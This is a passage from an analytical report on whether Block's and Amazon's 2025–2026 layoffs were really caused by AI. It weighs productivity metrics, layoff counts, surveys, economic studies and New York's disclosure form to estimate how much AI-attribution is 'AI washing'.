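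Growth alone would have raised the figure by 18%, and the job cuts alone by 70%. Because the two effects multiply, it is natural to divide the doubling between them in proportion to their logarithms, which attributes about three-quarters of it to the job cuts.

AI does not account for all of the remaining quarter either. Block's gross profit grew by about 16% in 2025, before the cut, so the 18% growth forecast for 2026 was close to its existing rate. Crediting AI with the growth would require knowing how much slower it would have been without the new tools.

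If a company dismisses 41% of its staff and its gross profit grows by 18% in the first year, its gross profit per employee doubles. This would happen whether AI had taken over the work of everyone who left or the company had never needed them. It would also happen if the company did need them but the damage took two years to appear, as old software went unmaintained and customers gradually left. The ratio could eventually reveal that damage if gross profit began to fall, but it could never show whether AI had replaced the workers or the company had been overstaffed.

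The measure is also generous to a lender, since it ignores loan losses. Block could raise the ratio by lending more freely.

### What Block has released

Data on how much work Block's remaining staff do, and how well, would be better evidence. Block published two such measurements in May. According to the first, production code changes per engineer had risen more than 2.5 times between January and mid-April.

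Taken at face value, a 2.5-fold increase in changes per engineer is far larger than the 40% increase Ahuja reported in February. It would let 1,400 engineers make as many changes as 3,500 did before, which would justify 2,100 job cuts instead of 1,000. It also suggests that the tools were improving about as fast as Dorsey had said.

But the layoffs fell in the middle of the period, and they could have raised the average by themselves. If five of a company's ten engineers make eight changes a week and the other five make two, the average is five. Dismissing the five who make the fewest changes raises the average to eight, an increase of 60%, although nobody is working any faster. Managers probably did favour productive engineers when deciding whom to keep. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole increase, though, because Block's figure would require the average in this example to reach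 12.5.

The count may also include work that no engineer did. By early April an internal AI tool called Builderbot was making 15% of Block's production code changes, with a person deciding only whether to release them. If those changes count towards the average, engineers' own output slightly more than doubled. Builderbot's share is the better measure of displacement, because it covers finished work that an engineer would once have had to write. But 15% of the changes may not be 15% of the work, since software tends to take over small and repetitive changes first.

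Builderbot and similar tools also reviewed more than 90% of proposed changes in the first half of April. If the AI reviewers are reliable, Block has removed the bottleneck that Jones could not remove in 2025.

Dorsey had complained in 2025 that new features were not arriving any sooner. In August 2026, he claimed that Block was developing and shipping products faster with AI despite having cut nearly half its staff, and that other businesses could copy the strategy (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

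Block has kept releasing products since the cut. By May it had added Moneybot, an AI assistant that watches for problems such as forgotten subscriptions, to Cash App, and had offered a similar tool, Managerbot, to more than a million Square sellers. In the autumn it introduced a self-service restaurant kiosk that takes spoken orders. These launches don't show that Block is releasing products faster than before. Showing that would require comparing how long similar products took from first work to release before and after the cut, and code changes per engineer are a poor substitute for that comparison.

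The product Dorsey credits most is Neighborhoods, a loyalty scheme that connects Cash App users with local shops that use Square. *How Block added 30,000 merchants to its new network* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that Block had added 30,000 sellers to the scheme by September. In November, Dorsey called it a key driver of Cash App's growth to 60 million monthly users. Neither the seller numbers nor the user growth is good evidence of faster development. Dorsey first outlined the idea in 2024. In April, Block added more sellers than in the scheme's whole previous history, but it had just begun to enrol them automatically, which depends more on a decision than on engineering work. Cash App's monthly users grew by about 4%, no faster than in the first quarter.

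### Reliability, rehiring and contractors

Block also measured the share of code changes followed by an incident, such as a fault that affects customers. In the first quarter of 2026, this share was more than 70% lower than a year earlier and more than 40% lower than in the previous quarter. Block credited its investments in AI and a "broader focus on reliability".

Together, the two percentages imply that the rate had already halved by the end of 2025, before the layoffs and mostly before the coding models of that winter. If the rate was 100 in the first quarter of 2025, it was about 30 a year later, which was 40% below the previous quarter's rate of about 50. Only this later fall is relevant to the effect of the layoffs, and most of the dismissed staff were still working for the first two months of that quarter. Block added that the rate had kept improving in the two months after the cut.

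The total number of incidents can also stay the same when the rate per change falls, if there are more changes. Suppose Block went from 3,500 engineers to 2,000 and each of them made 2.5 times as many changes. The total number of changes would rise by 43%. With 40% fewer incidents per change, customers would see about 14% fewer incidents overall, a much smaller improvement than Block's headline figure. The numbers of engineers are guesses, and a count of incidents treats a misplaced button the same as a payment system failure. Even so, these figures give little support to critics who expected the cuts to make Block's services unreliable.

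Block's legal costs don't provide such support. Most of the $435 million of special charges in the third quarter was for legal matters, and Law360's *Block Seeks $764M Deal To End DOJ Cash App Fraud Probe* describes a tentative settlement with the US Department of Justice over claims that Block ignored fraud on Cash App. Federal investigations of this kind usually take years, so the conduct very probably came before the layoffs. The case does show how expensive weak controls can be, and why Block's managers were wary of cutting compliance staff.

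Some employees returned to Block after the cuts. Value the Markets' *Rehiring Amid Workforce Reductions* names Andrew Harvard, a design engineer whom Block had laid off by accident, and Chane Rennie, a head of creative strategy who returned a week after announcing his departure. Richard Hesse, the technical lead for Square's online shops and site operations, persuaded senior managers that members of his team were essential, and Block took some of them back.

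Hesse's case is the most informative of the three because, in the opinion of the engineer responsible for the work, neither AI nor the remaining colleagues could take over what these people did. But any hurried layoff of more than 4,000 people would lead to a handful of returns. If AI had failed badly at the work, Block would probably have had to rehire hundreds of people, and the known cases are far fewer.

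It is harder to rule out that Block replaced some of the employees with contractors. That would have reduced its headcount and raised its gross profit per employee without AI replacing anyone. Block gave no figure for contractors in its May letter. It spent less on product development after the cut, which puts some limit on how many contractors it could have hired, but a few hundred would not show up in its accounts.

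### How Dorsey's account changed

By the end of the year Dorsey was putting more weight on Block's organisation. On 5 December the Spanish news site Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reported that he had explained the 4,000 dismissals by citing a chain of command that slowed the flow of information and a model with fewer bosses. This sounds similar to Jassy's explanation for Amazon's cuts. It is more a change of emphasis than a new explanation, since Dorsey had praised flatter teams on the day of the announcement and in the spring had described how an AI system might take over the part of a manager's job that involves passing on information.

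If Block removed managers because AI could now pass information around, AI was the reason. But if it removed them because long chains of command are slow, it could have done so in 2019, without AI. Dorsey had called part of the AI system a research bet, so many of the managers must have left before anything was ready to replace them.

Removing managers also cannot explain most of Block's cut. If each manager had five direct reports, a company of 10,205 people had about 2,000 managers. Dismissing all of them would have accounted for less than half of the reduction, and Block plainly kept some. To explain the cuts among non-managers, Dorsey still needs either his original argument about tools or the over-hiring he had admitted to.

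In the autumn Block launched Builderlab, a platform that offers its internal AI tools to other companies. It is built on Buzz, open-source software in which people and AI agents work together. At the launch in San Francisco, Dorsey said that Block had made the tools because it needed them, and was opening them to others because he saw a business opportunity much larger than Block. Jennings told Reuters that the company expected its first direct revenue from AI tools in the fourth quarter.

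The claim that Block runs on 6,000 people because of its AI now also serves as advertising for Builderlab. Potential customers would be far less interested in a company that had hired too many people and then dismissed them. Dorsey therefore has the same kind of interest in the claim as Altman has in talk of real displacement, which is a reason to treat his statements from the summer onwards with more caution than those of February, when Block was still giving Goose away. He may have been planning the business even then. Paying customers, however, will be able to find out whether the tools let them do the same work with fewer people, which Block's own accounts cannot show.

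### The cuts of 4 November

On 4 November, the day after Block raised its forecasts, it told more employees in Cash App and Square that they were losing their jobs. Business Insider, which saw the message, reported the cuts, and Baller Alert summarised the report. Block did not say how many people were affected and declined to comment. It had completed February's layoffs in the second quarter, so this was a new round.

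Eight months earlier, Dorsey had justified cutting so many jobs at once by warning that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. The new cuts make that argument look weaker, but they were always likely if, as he also claimed, the tools were improving every week. To avoid a second round, he would have had to guess in February how good the tools would eventually become and cut enough jobs in advance. Either he guessed too low or Block had ordinary reasons to trim its costs again.

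The choice of departments supports the first possibility. The message named customer operations, risk operations, and the group that produces training and other content. Much of the work in such departments is answering similar questions, checking flagged transactions and writing instructions, which language models do well. Risk operations is close to compliance, where Block had held back in February, so the cuts there may mean that managers now trusted the tools with more of this work.

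In the message, Block said it was "using better tools to handle routine tasks" and moving employees to more complex work. Dorsey's February note called AI "intelligence tools" throughout, so "tools" is how Block's managers talk about AI. Its use here is not a sign that the company had become reluctant to cite AI, perhaps because of the reaction in February. The sentence describes displacement more directly than anything in the February announcement, which was about how to build a company. The message went to the people losing their jobs and not to investors, so its writers also had less to gain from making the cuts sound innovative. However, the message also mentioned changing responsibilities and reporting lines, so even here AI was only one of the reasons.

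It is hard to judge the significance of Block's November cuts without knowing how many jobs were lost. Dismissing 60 people would be a routine reorganisation for a large company, but dismissing 600, a tenth of the workforce, would be serious evidence that AI was taking over support and risk work.

The new terms included three months of health cover, down from six in February. Basic severance for American staff fell from 20 weeks' pay to seven, plus a week for each year of service, though employees who signed an agreement could also be paid for 90 days without working. If the 90 days come on top of the seven weeks, the two packages are worth about the same in pay.

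### Amazon's later cuts

Amazon also kept cutting jobs, with smaller rounds in July, October and December 2026, and in December it denied that AI was behind them. Three rounds in half a year look rather like the "new rhythm" that Galetti ruled out in January, although she spoke only of broad cuts.

The December denial is in one way more significant than Jassy's in October 2025, which applied only to that time. Amazon was still giving the same answer more than a year later, when much better AI agents were available. Either AI had not yet begun to replace Amazon's corporate staff on any scale, or Amazon preferred not to say that it had.

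A third possibility is that AI was reducing the need for staff without causing layoffs that had to be announced. Suppose AI lets a team of 20 do its work with 18 people. If two people leave during the year, the manager can choose not to replace them, and nobody is laid off. Amazon's denial would then be true of its layoffs, while Jassy's forecast of a smaller corporate workforce would also be coming true. Checking that forecast would require Amazon's total number of corporate staff for each year, because a count of layoffs leaves out both new hires and people who left and weren't replaced.

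## What surveys and layoff counts show about AI as a cause

Altman said he did not know what percentage of AI-attributed layoffs was AI washing. Calculating that percentage would require knowing how many job cuts employers attribute to AI and how many of those they would have made without it. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes the first number every month. Nobody publishes the second, and economists studying AI's effect on employment have mostly measured other things.

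### Counting the reasons employers give

Challenger tracks job cuts announced by US-based employers and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. It draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments, according to CME Group (2026). Because the count covers planned cuts, the actual losses may come weeks or months later and may be smaller (KRDO, 2026). Some of the people counted will leave through early retirement.

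Challenger, Gray & Christmas has tracked AI as a reason for job cuts since 2023. It relies on employers' own explanations, so its AI total includes any AI washing, such as cuts that a company blames on AI but made because it had over-hired. The firm's headlines can obscure this, as when it announced in June that AI "drives" job cuts. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, was more careful in its *Challenger Report* (2026) on January's cuts, saying it was "difficult to say how big an impact AI is having on layoffs specifically" and noting that investors seemed to reward companies that mentioned AI.

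Employers cited AI for 54,836 of the 1,206,374 job cuts they announced in 2025, or 4.5%. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Layoffs Plunge 55% to 48,307 in February; Hiring Plans Down 56% YTD* (2026) also separately lists 20,219 cuts under "technological update (possibly AI)". Adding those would raise the AI total by 37%, so the figure depends partly on how the firm classifies vague announcements.

The newest *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), published on 3 December, counts 75,321 announced job cuts in November and 692,510 in the first 11 months of 2026. Employers cited AI for 20,992 of the November cuts and 142,393 of the 11-month total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. The table combines these figures with those from the firm's earlier reports. The March and April numbers come from rounded percentages.

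| 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7% |
| February | 4,680 | 48,307 | 10% |
| March | about 15,300 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April | about 21,500 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June to September | about 32,400 | about 175,400 | 18% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

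Layoffs attributed to AI fell sharply between May and October and rose again in November. The swings are so large because a few big employers can dominate a month's total and because employers may change the explanation they prefer, not because AI's ability to do office work fell and then recovered.

In November, for example, Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, announced that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company is based, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those were Procter & Gamble's and Challenger attributed them to AI, this one plan supplied up to three-quarters of the month's AI total. Many of the jobs would still exist for years, so these would be anticipatory cuts. Challenger counts such cuts in the same way as layoffs of workers whom software has already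 replaced.

In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger said that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI and tying it to "long-term plans for how the work gets done". If so, the count increasingly reflects what managers expect AI to do.

### Why the share depends on the comparison

The rise in AI's share of announced job cuts from under 5% to 21% overstates the growth in cuts attributed to AI. Those cuts were 160% higher in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier, but total announced cuts fell by 41%. The 2025 total included nearly 294,000 jobs cut by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. Had employers announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, AI's share would have been about 12%.

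The difference is much larger when AI-attributed cuts are compared with all layoffs in the country. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers of all sizes and counts roughly 1.75 million layoffs and dismissals a month, or about 21 million a year. The announcements Challenger collected in 2025 amounted to less than 6% of that yearly total.

| Period | Attributed to AI | Share of announced cuts | Share of all layoffs and dismissals |
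|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | 4.5% | about 0.3% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% | about 0.7% |

The last figure assumes that layoffs continued at the same monthly rate in 2026. AI's share of announced cuts looks 17 times larger than its share of all layoffs in 2025 and, on that assumption, nearly 28 times larger in 2026.

Neither comparison is quite fair. Large companies make most of the announcements and are also the most likely to talk about AI. The government's figure includes job losses that nobody would expect AI to explain, such as those of a waiter fired for lateness or a shop assistant whose Christmas job ends. It also covers only jobs in the United States, whereas American companies' announcements often include staff abroad, as Block's did. If a small firm dismisses two bookkeepers because of AI, the government counts them but Challenger probably doesn't.

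Employers blame AI for a fifth of job cuts or for less than 1% of them, depending on which total is used. Neither figure helps estimate Altman's percentage, because changing the total doesn't change the number of cuts falsely blamed on AI.

### Where Amazon's and Block's cuts went in the count

Challenger does not publish a list of companies and their reasons, but its totals show that it cannot have attributed all of Amazon's second round of cuts to AI. Employers cited AI for only 7,624 cuts in January 2026, less than half of the 16,000 that Amazon announced that month. Some of those 7,624 were probably at the chemical company Dow, which had cited AI and automation. Andy Challenger said Amazon's cuts appeared to be due more to over-hiring and removing organizational layers than to AI.

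Challenger, Gray & Christmas may have counted Amazon's October 2025 round in a different category. *Job Cuts Surpass 1 Million; Highest October Total Since 2003* (2025) attributes only 7,588 cuts to restructuring, the natural label for Jassy's explanation, so Amazon's 14,000 cannot all be there. It attributes 50,437 to cost-cutting, but a single very large cut in Georgia seems to have filled nearly all of that category, since employers in the state announced 46,710 cuts that month and the warehousing industry announced 47,878. The remaining categories large enough to include all 14,000 are AI (31,039), market and economic conditions (21,104) and closings (16,739).

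Challenger may even have counted 30,000 Amazon cuts in October. Employers in Washington State, where Challenger seems to have listed Amazon's January cuts, announced 40,108 cuts in October, more than in the previous nine months combined. *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to 175% Yearly Jump in Layoffs*, PYMNTS's summary of Challenger's report, put Amazon's planned cuts at "up to 30,000", the leaked figure. If Challenger used that figure and assigned it to a single reason, the reason would have to be AI, the only category large enough to include it.

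In that case, Amazon would account for more than half of the job cuts that Challenger attributed to AI in 2025. Without Amazon's cuts, AI's share of all cuts that year would fall from 4.5% to about 2%. If Challenger instead counted 14,000 of Amazon's cuts under AI, the share without them would be 3.4%. Either way, much of the AI total would come from Amazon, whose chief executive had denied that AI was driving the cuts. Axios reported the denial in *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025), six days before Challenger published its report.

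This is an inference from totals, and Challenger may have divided Amazon's cuts among several reasons. If the inference is right, the AI total contains an error unrelated to AI washing. Galetti had discussed AI in her message to staff, and whoever classified the cut could have taken AI as the reason for it, as many reporters did.

Block's case is simpler. CFO Dive (2026) named it among the technology companies behind the rise in that industry's cuts early in the year. Dorsey had given AI as his main reason for Block's 4,000 cuts, and the 4,680 cuts for which employers cited AI in February are enough to include them. If Challenger counted Block's cuts under AI, they made up about 85% of the month's AI total.

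A layoff count that lists each announcement under one main reason can't show partial causes. Such a count would have listed all 4,000 of Block's cuts under AI, although the performance reviews that Block was already conducting suggest that AI accounted for about 3,000 at most.

### What executives reported in a survey

Executives have less reason to mention AI in a confidential survey than when addressing investors. In February 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation that circulates economists' working papers, published a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their companies used AI, but around 90% reported that it had not affected employment over the previous three years.

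This is good evidence that AI had rarely changed the size of a company's workforce by the start of 2026. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary employers were dismissing people because of AI without saying so.

The finding shows much less about the companies that did blame AI. Challenger recorded nearly 450 job-cut plans in October 2025, and only some of those employers cited AI. They are so few among the millions of companies in the United States that nine in ten executives would still have reported no effect, whether the companies that publicly blamed AI were all telling the truth or all lying.

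The 90% is also a share of companies, not of jobs. In a group of 100 companies, 90 might have 50 employees each and the other ten 5,000 each. If AI led each of the large companies to cut 5% of its staff, 90% of the companies would report no effect, but 2,500 people would have lost their jobs. The three years the survey covered also ended at about the time coding models improved sharply, so it could hardly reflect decisions like Block's.

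The executives expected a larger effect over the following three years, forecasting on average that AI would reduce employment at their companies by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4%. For a company of Block's former size, 0.7% is about 70 jobs. These executives evidently did not share Dorsey's belief that most companies would make changes like Block's within a year. They may be underestimating the effect, but managers in McKinsey's surveys had overestimated how often AI would reduce headcount.

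### Estimates that do not rely on employers' reasons

Economists can also look for AI's effect in employment data instead of relying on what employers say. They usually compare industries or occupations that use AI heavily with others that don't. If AI destroys jobs, employment in the first group should fall relative to the second after AI spreads.

The best-known running estimate of layoffs attributed to AI comes from Goldman Sachs, the investment bank. Its economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They included a cut only if the company had named AI as the reason. Their count therefore has the same weakness as Challenger's, which stood at about 193,000 by the end of October, and neither can be used to confirm the other.

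As of June 2026, Goldman's separate modelled estimate was that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, after allowing for jobs it added there. In the December edition, Dong and Briggs reported that industries with higher AI adoption had higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker payroll growth. They called the relationship statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce it. The weakness was in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

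The industries that adopted AI early also differ from the rest in other ways. Technology companies hired exceptionally fast in 2021 and 2022, so they might have shrunk afterwards even without AI. A significant correlation does not rule this out, because over-hiring would produce one too. The list of affected jobs is more persuasive, since language models are good at customer service and marketing text, but many companies also cut marketing to save money. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Goldman's own view from August that the effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

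The 11,000 jobs a month and the roughly 13,000 a month that employers attributed to AI in 2026 are different sets of jobs, so dividing one by the other does not show that about 85% of the attributions were honest. Suppose one company blames AI for ten dismissals it would have made anyway, while another leaves nine posts empty because AI now does the work, but doesn't announce it. Challenger would record ten jobs lost to AI, and an economist with perfect data would find that AI had eliminated nine. The ratio would be 90%, even though all ten attributed cuts were AI washing.

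Employers' reluctance to dismiss people in good times also makes the data harder to interpret. In October, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported Briggs's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. A manager may discover in 2026 that software can do the work of five people, keep them while business is good, and dismiss them in the next recession. The manager would then probably blame the economy, which is the reverse of AI washing, and Challenger would record that reason. By October 2026, employers had attributed 130,531 cuts to market and economic conditions, more than to AI, and some of those jobs may have been cut partly because AI could do them.

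Goldman forecast that AI would displace one worker in 11, and *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the bank as believing that the layoffs were only delayed. Briggs's finding also helps explain how the bank could hold both views. The forecast may prove right, but that would not show whether companies that have already blamed AI were telling the truth.

#### Younger workers and the mix of occupations

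Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, reports that researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found in an August 2026 study that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. An occupation is exposed if AI could do many of its tasks, as in programming or customer service.

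The lab first studied this in a 2025 paper that used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for many American employers. The researchers compared young workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same firms. This helps distinguish the effect of AI from that of over-hiring, because a firm that had over-hired might be expected to cut both junior programmers and junior maintenance staff. If only the programmers become scarcer, AI is a more likely cause.

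The method still can't rule out that firms had over-hired junior programmers in particular. Employment can also fall without layoffs if companies stop recruiting graduates while their staff grow older or leave. The Stanford result is therefore stronger evidence that AI affects employment than that it causes layoffs. It also has limited relevance to Amazon and Block, whose chief executives were talking about managers and whole departments.

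Early in the year, Fortune (2026) quoted the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, as concluding that the idea of AI roiling the job market "remains largely speculative". The lab tracks how quickly the mix of occupations in the American workforce is changing and compares this with the pace in the years after computers and the internet arrived. It had not found an unusual change.

That is a sensible way to look for an upheaval, but it could easily miss smaller effects. About 160 million Americans have jobs. Even if AI really caused every job cut that employers attributed to it in 2026, the total would be less than 0.1% of the workforce, and Block's 4,000 cuts would be too few to detect. The Yale and Stanford results are therefore compatible. AI could have made it much harder for a 23-year-old to find work as a programmer without noticeably changing the labour market as a whole.

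These studies give some support to Altman's claim that AI is displacing workers. But none of them starts with the layoffs that employers blamed on AI and works out which would have happened anyway. That would require internal records that companies have little reason to release.

### New York's question and the proposed federal law

Companies planning a large layoff in New York State must notify the state's labour department in advance. Since March 2025, the department has asked on the notice form whether technological innovation or automation is one of the reasons. Employers who tick that box must then name the technology, such as AI or robotics. By early 2026, none of the companies that had filed notices since the change, including Amazon, had ticked it.

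The boxes are unlikely to be blank by chance. Challenger recorded 81,701 announced job cuts in New York in the first ten months of 2025. If employers there had cited AI as often as employers nationally, they would have blamed it for about 3,600 of those cuts. The comparison is loose, since Challenger sometimes assigns a layoff to the state where a company has its headquarters and small layoffs don't require a notice, but one would still expect a few employers to have ticked the box.

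In Amazon's case, the blank box is consistent with what the company told reporters and investors. For companies that do cite AI publicly, a blank box on the state's form would suggest AI washing but not prove it, because the form and the press release may concern different things. An employer who dismisses people because he expects AI to do their work next year, or because he needs their salaries to pay for data centres, could reasonably answer that automation is not the reason, even though either cut would pass the counterfactual test.

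Companies also have different incentives when they answer New York's question than when they address investors. A chief executive may gain from telling investors that AI made job cuts possible, but gains nothing from ticking a box on a labour department form. Investors rarely read these forms, but unions, reporters and politicians who want to tax or restrict automation might. A false answer could bring legal trouble, which should encourage honesty, but a false "no" is about as hard to disprove as a false "yes". Companies may therefore have a reason to hide AI's role on the form rather than exaggerate it.

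The true number of job cuts caused by AI may not lie between the two sources' counts. Public statements can omit cuts that AI caused as well as include cuts wrongly attributed to it, so even the higher count could be too low.

On 5 November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner announced a bill that would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Employers would also have to report jobs they left unfilled because of AI and people they hired because of it. Data on unfilled jobs could matter most for a company like Amazon, since neither Challenger's count nor New York's form covers posts that managers leave empty because of AI.

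If companies had to report numbers, one that told investors AI had let it cut 1,000 jobs would have to put a similar number in its official report or explain the difference. Some companies would probably stop exaggerating, while others might stop mentioning AI altogether, even when it really was the reason. Much would depend on how the law defined an AI-related layoff. If it covered only jobs that AI already does, an employer could leave out every cut made in anticipation of what AI will do. If it covered any cut that AI had influenced, Amazon might have to report layoffs that Jassy said were about culture, because he and Galetti had both argued that AI made it more urgent to be lean.
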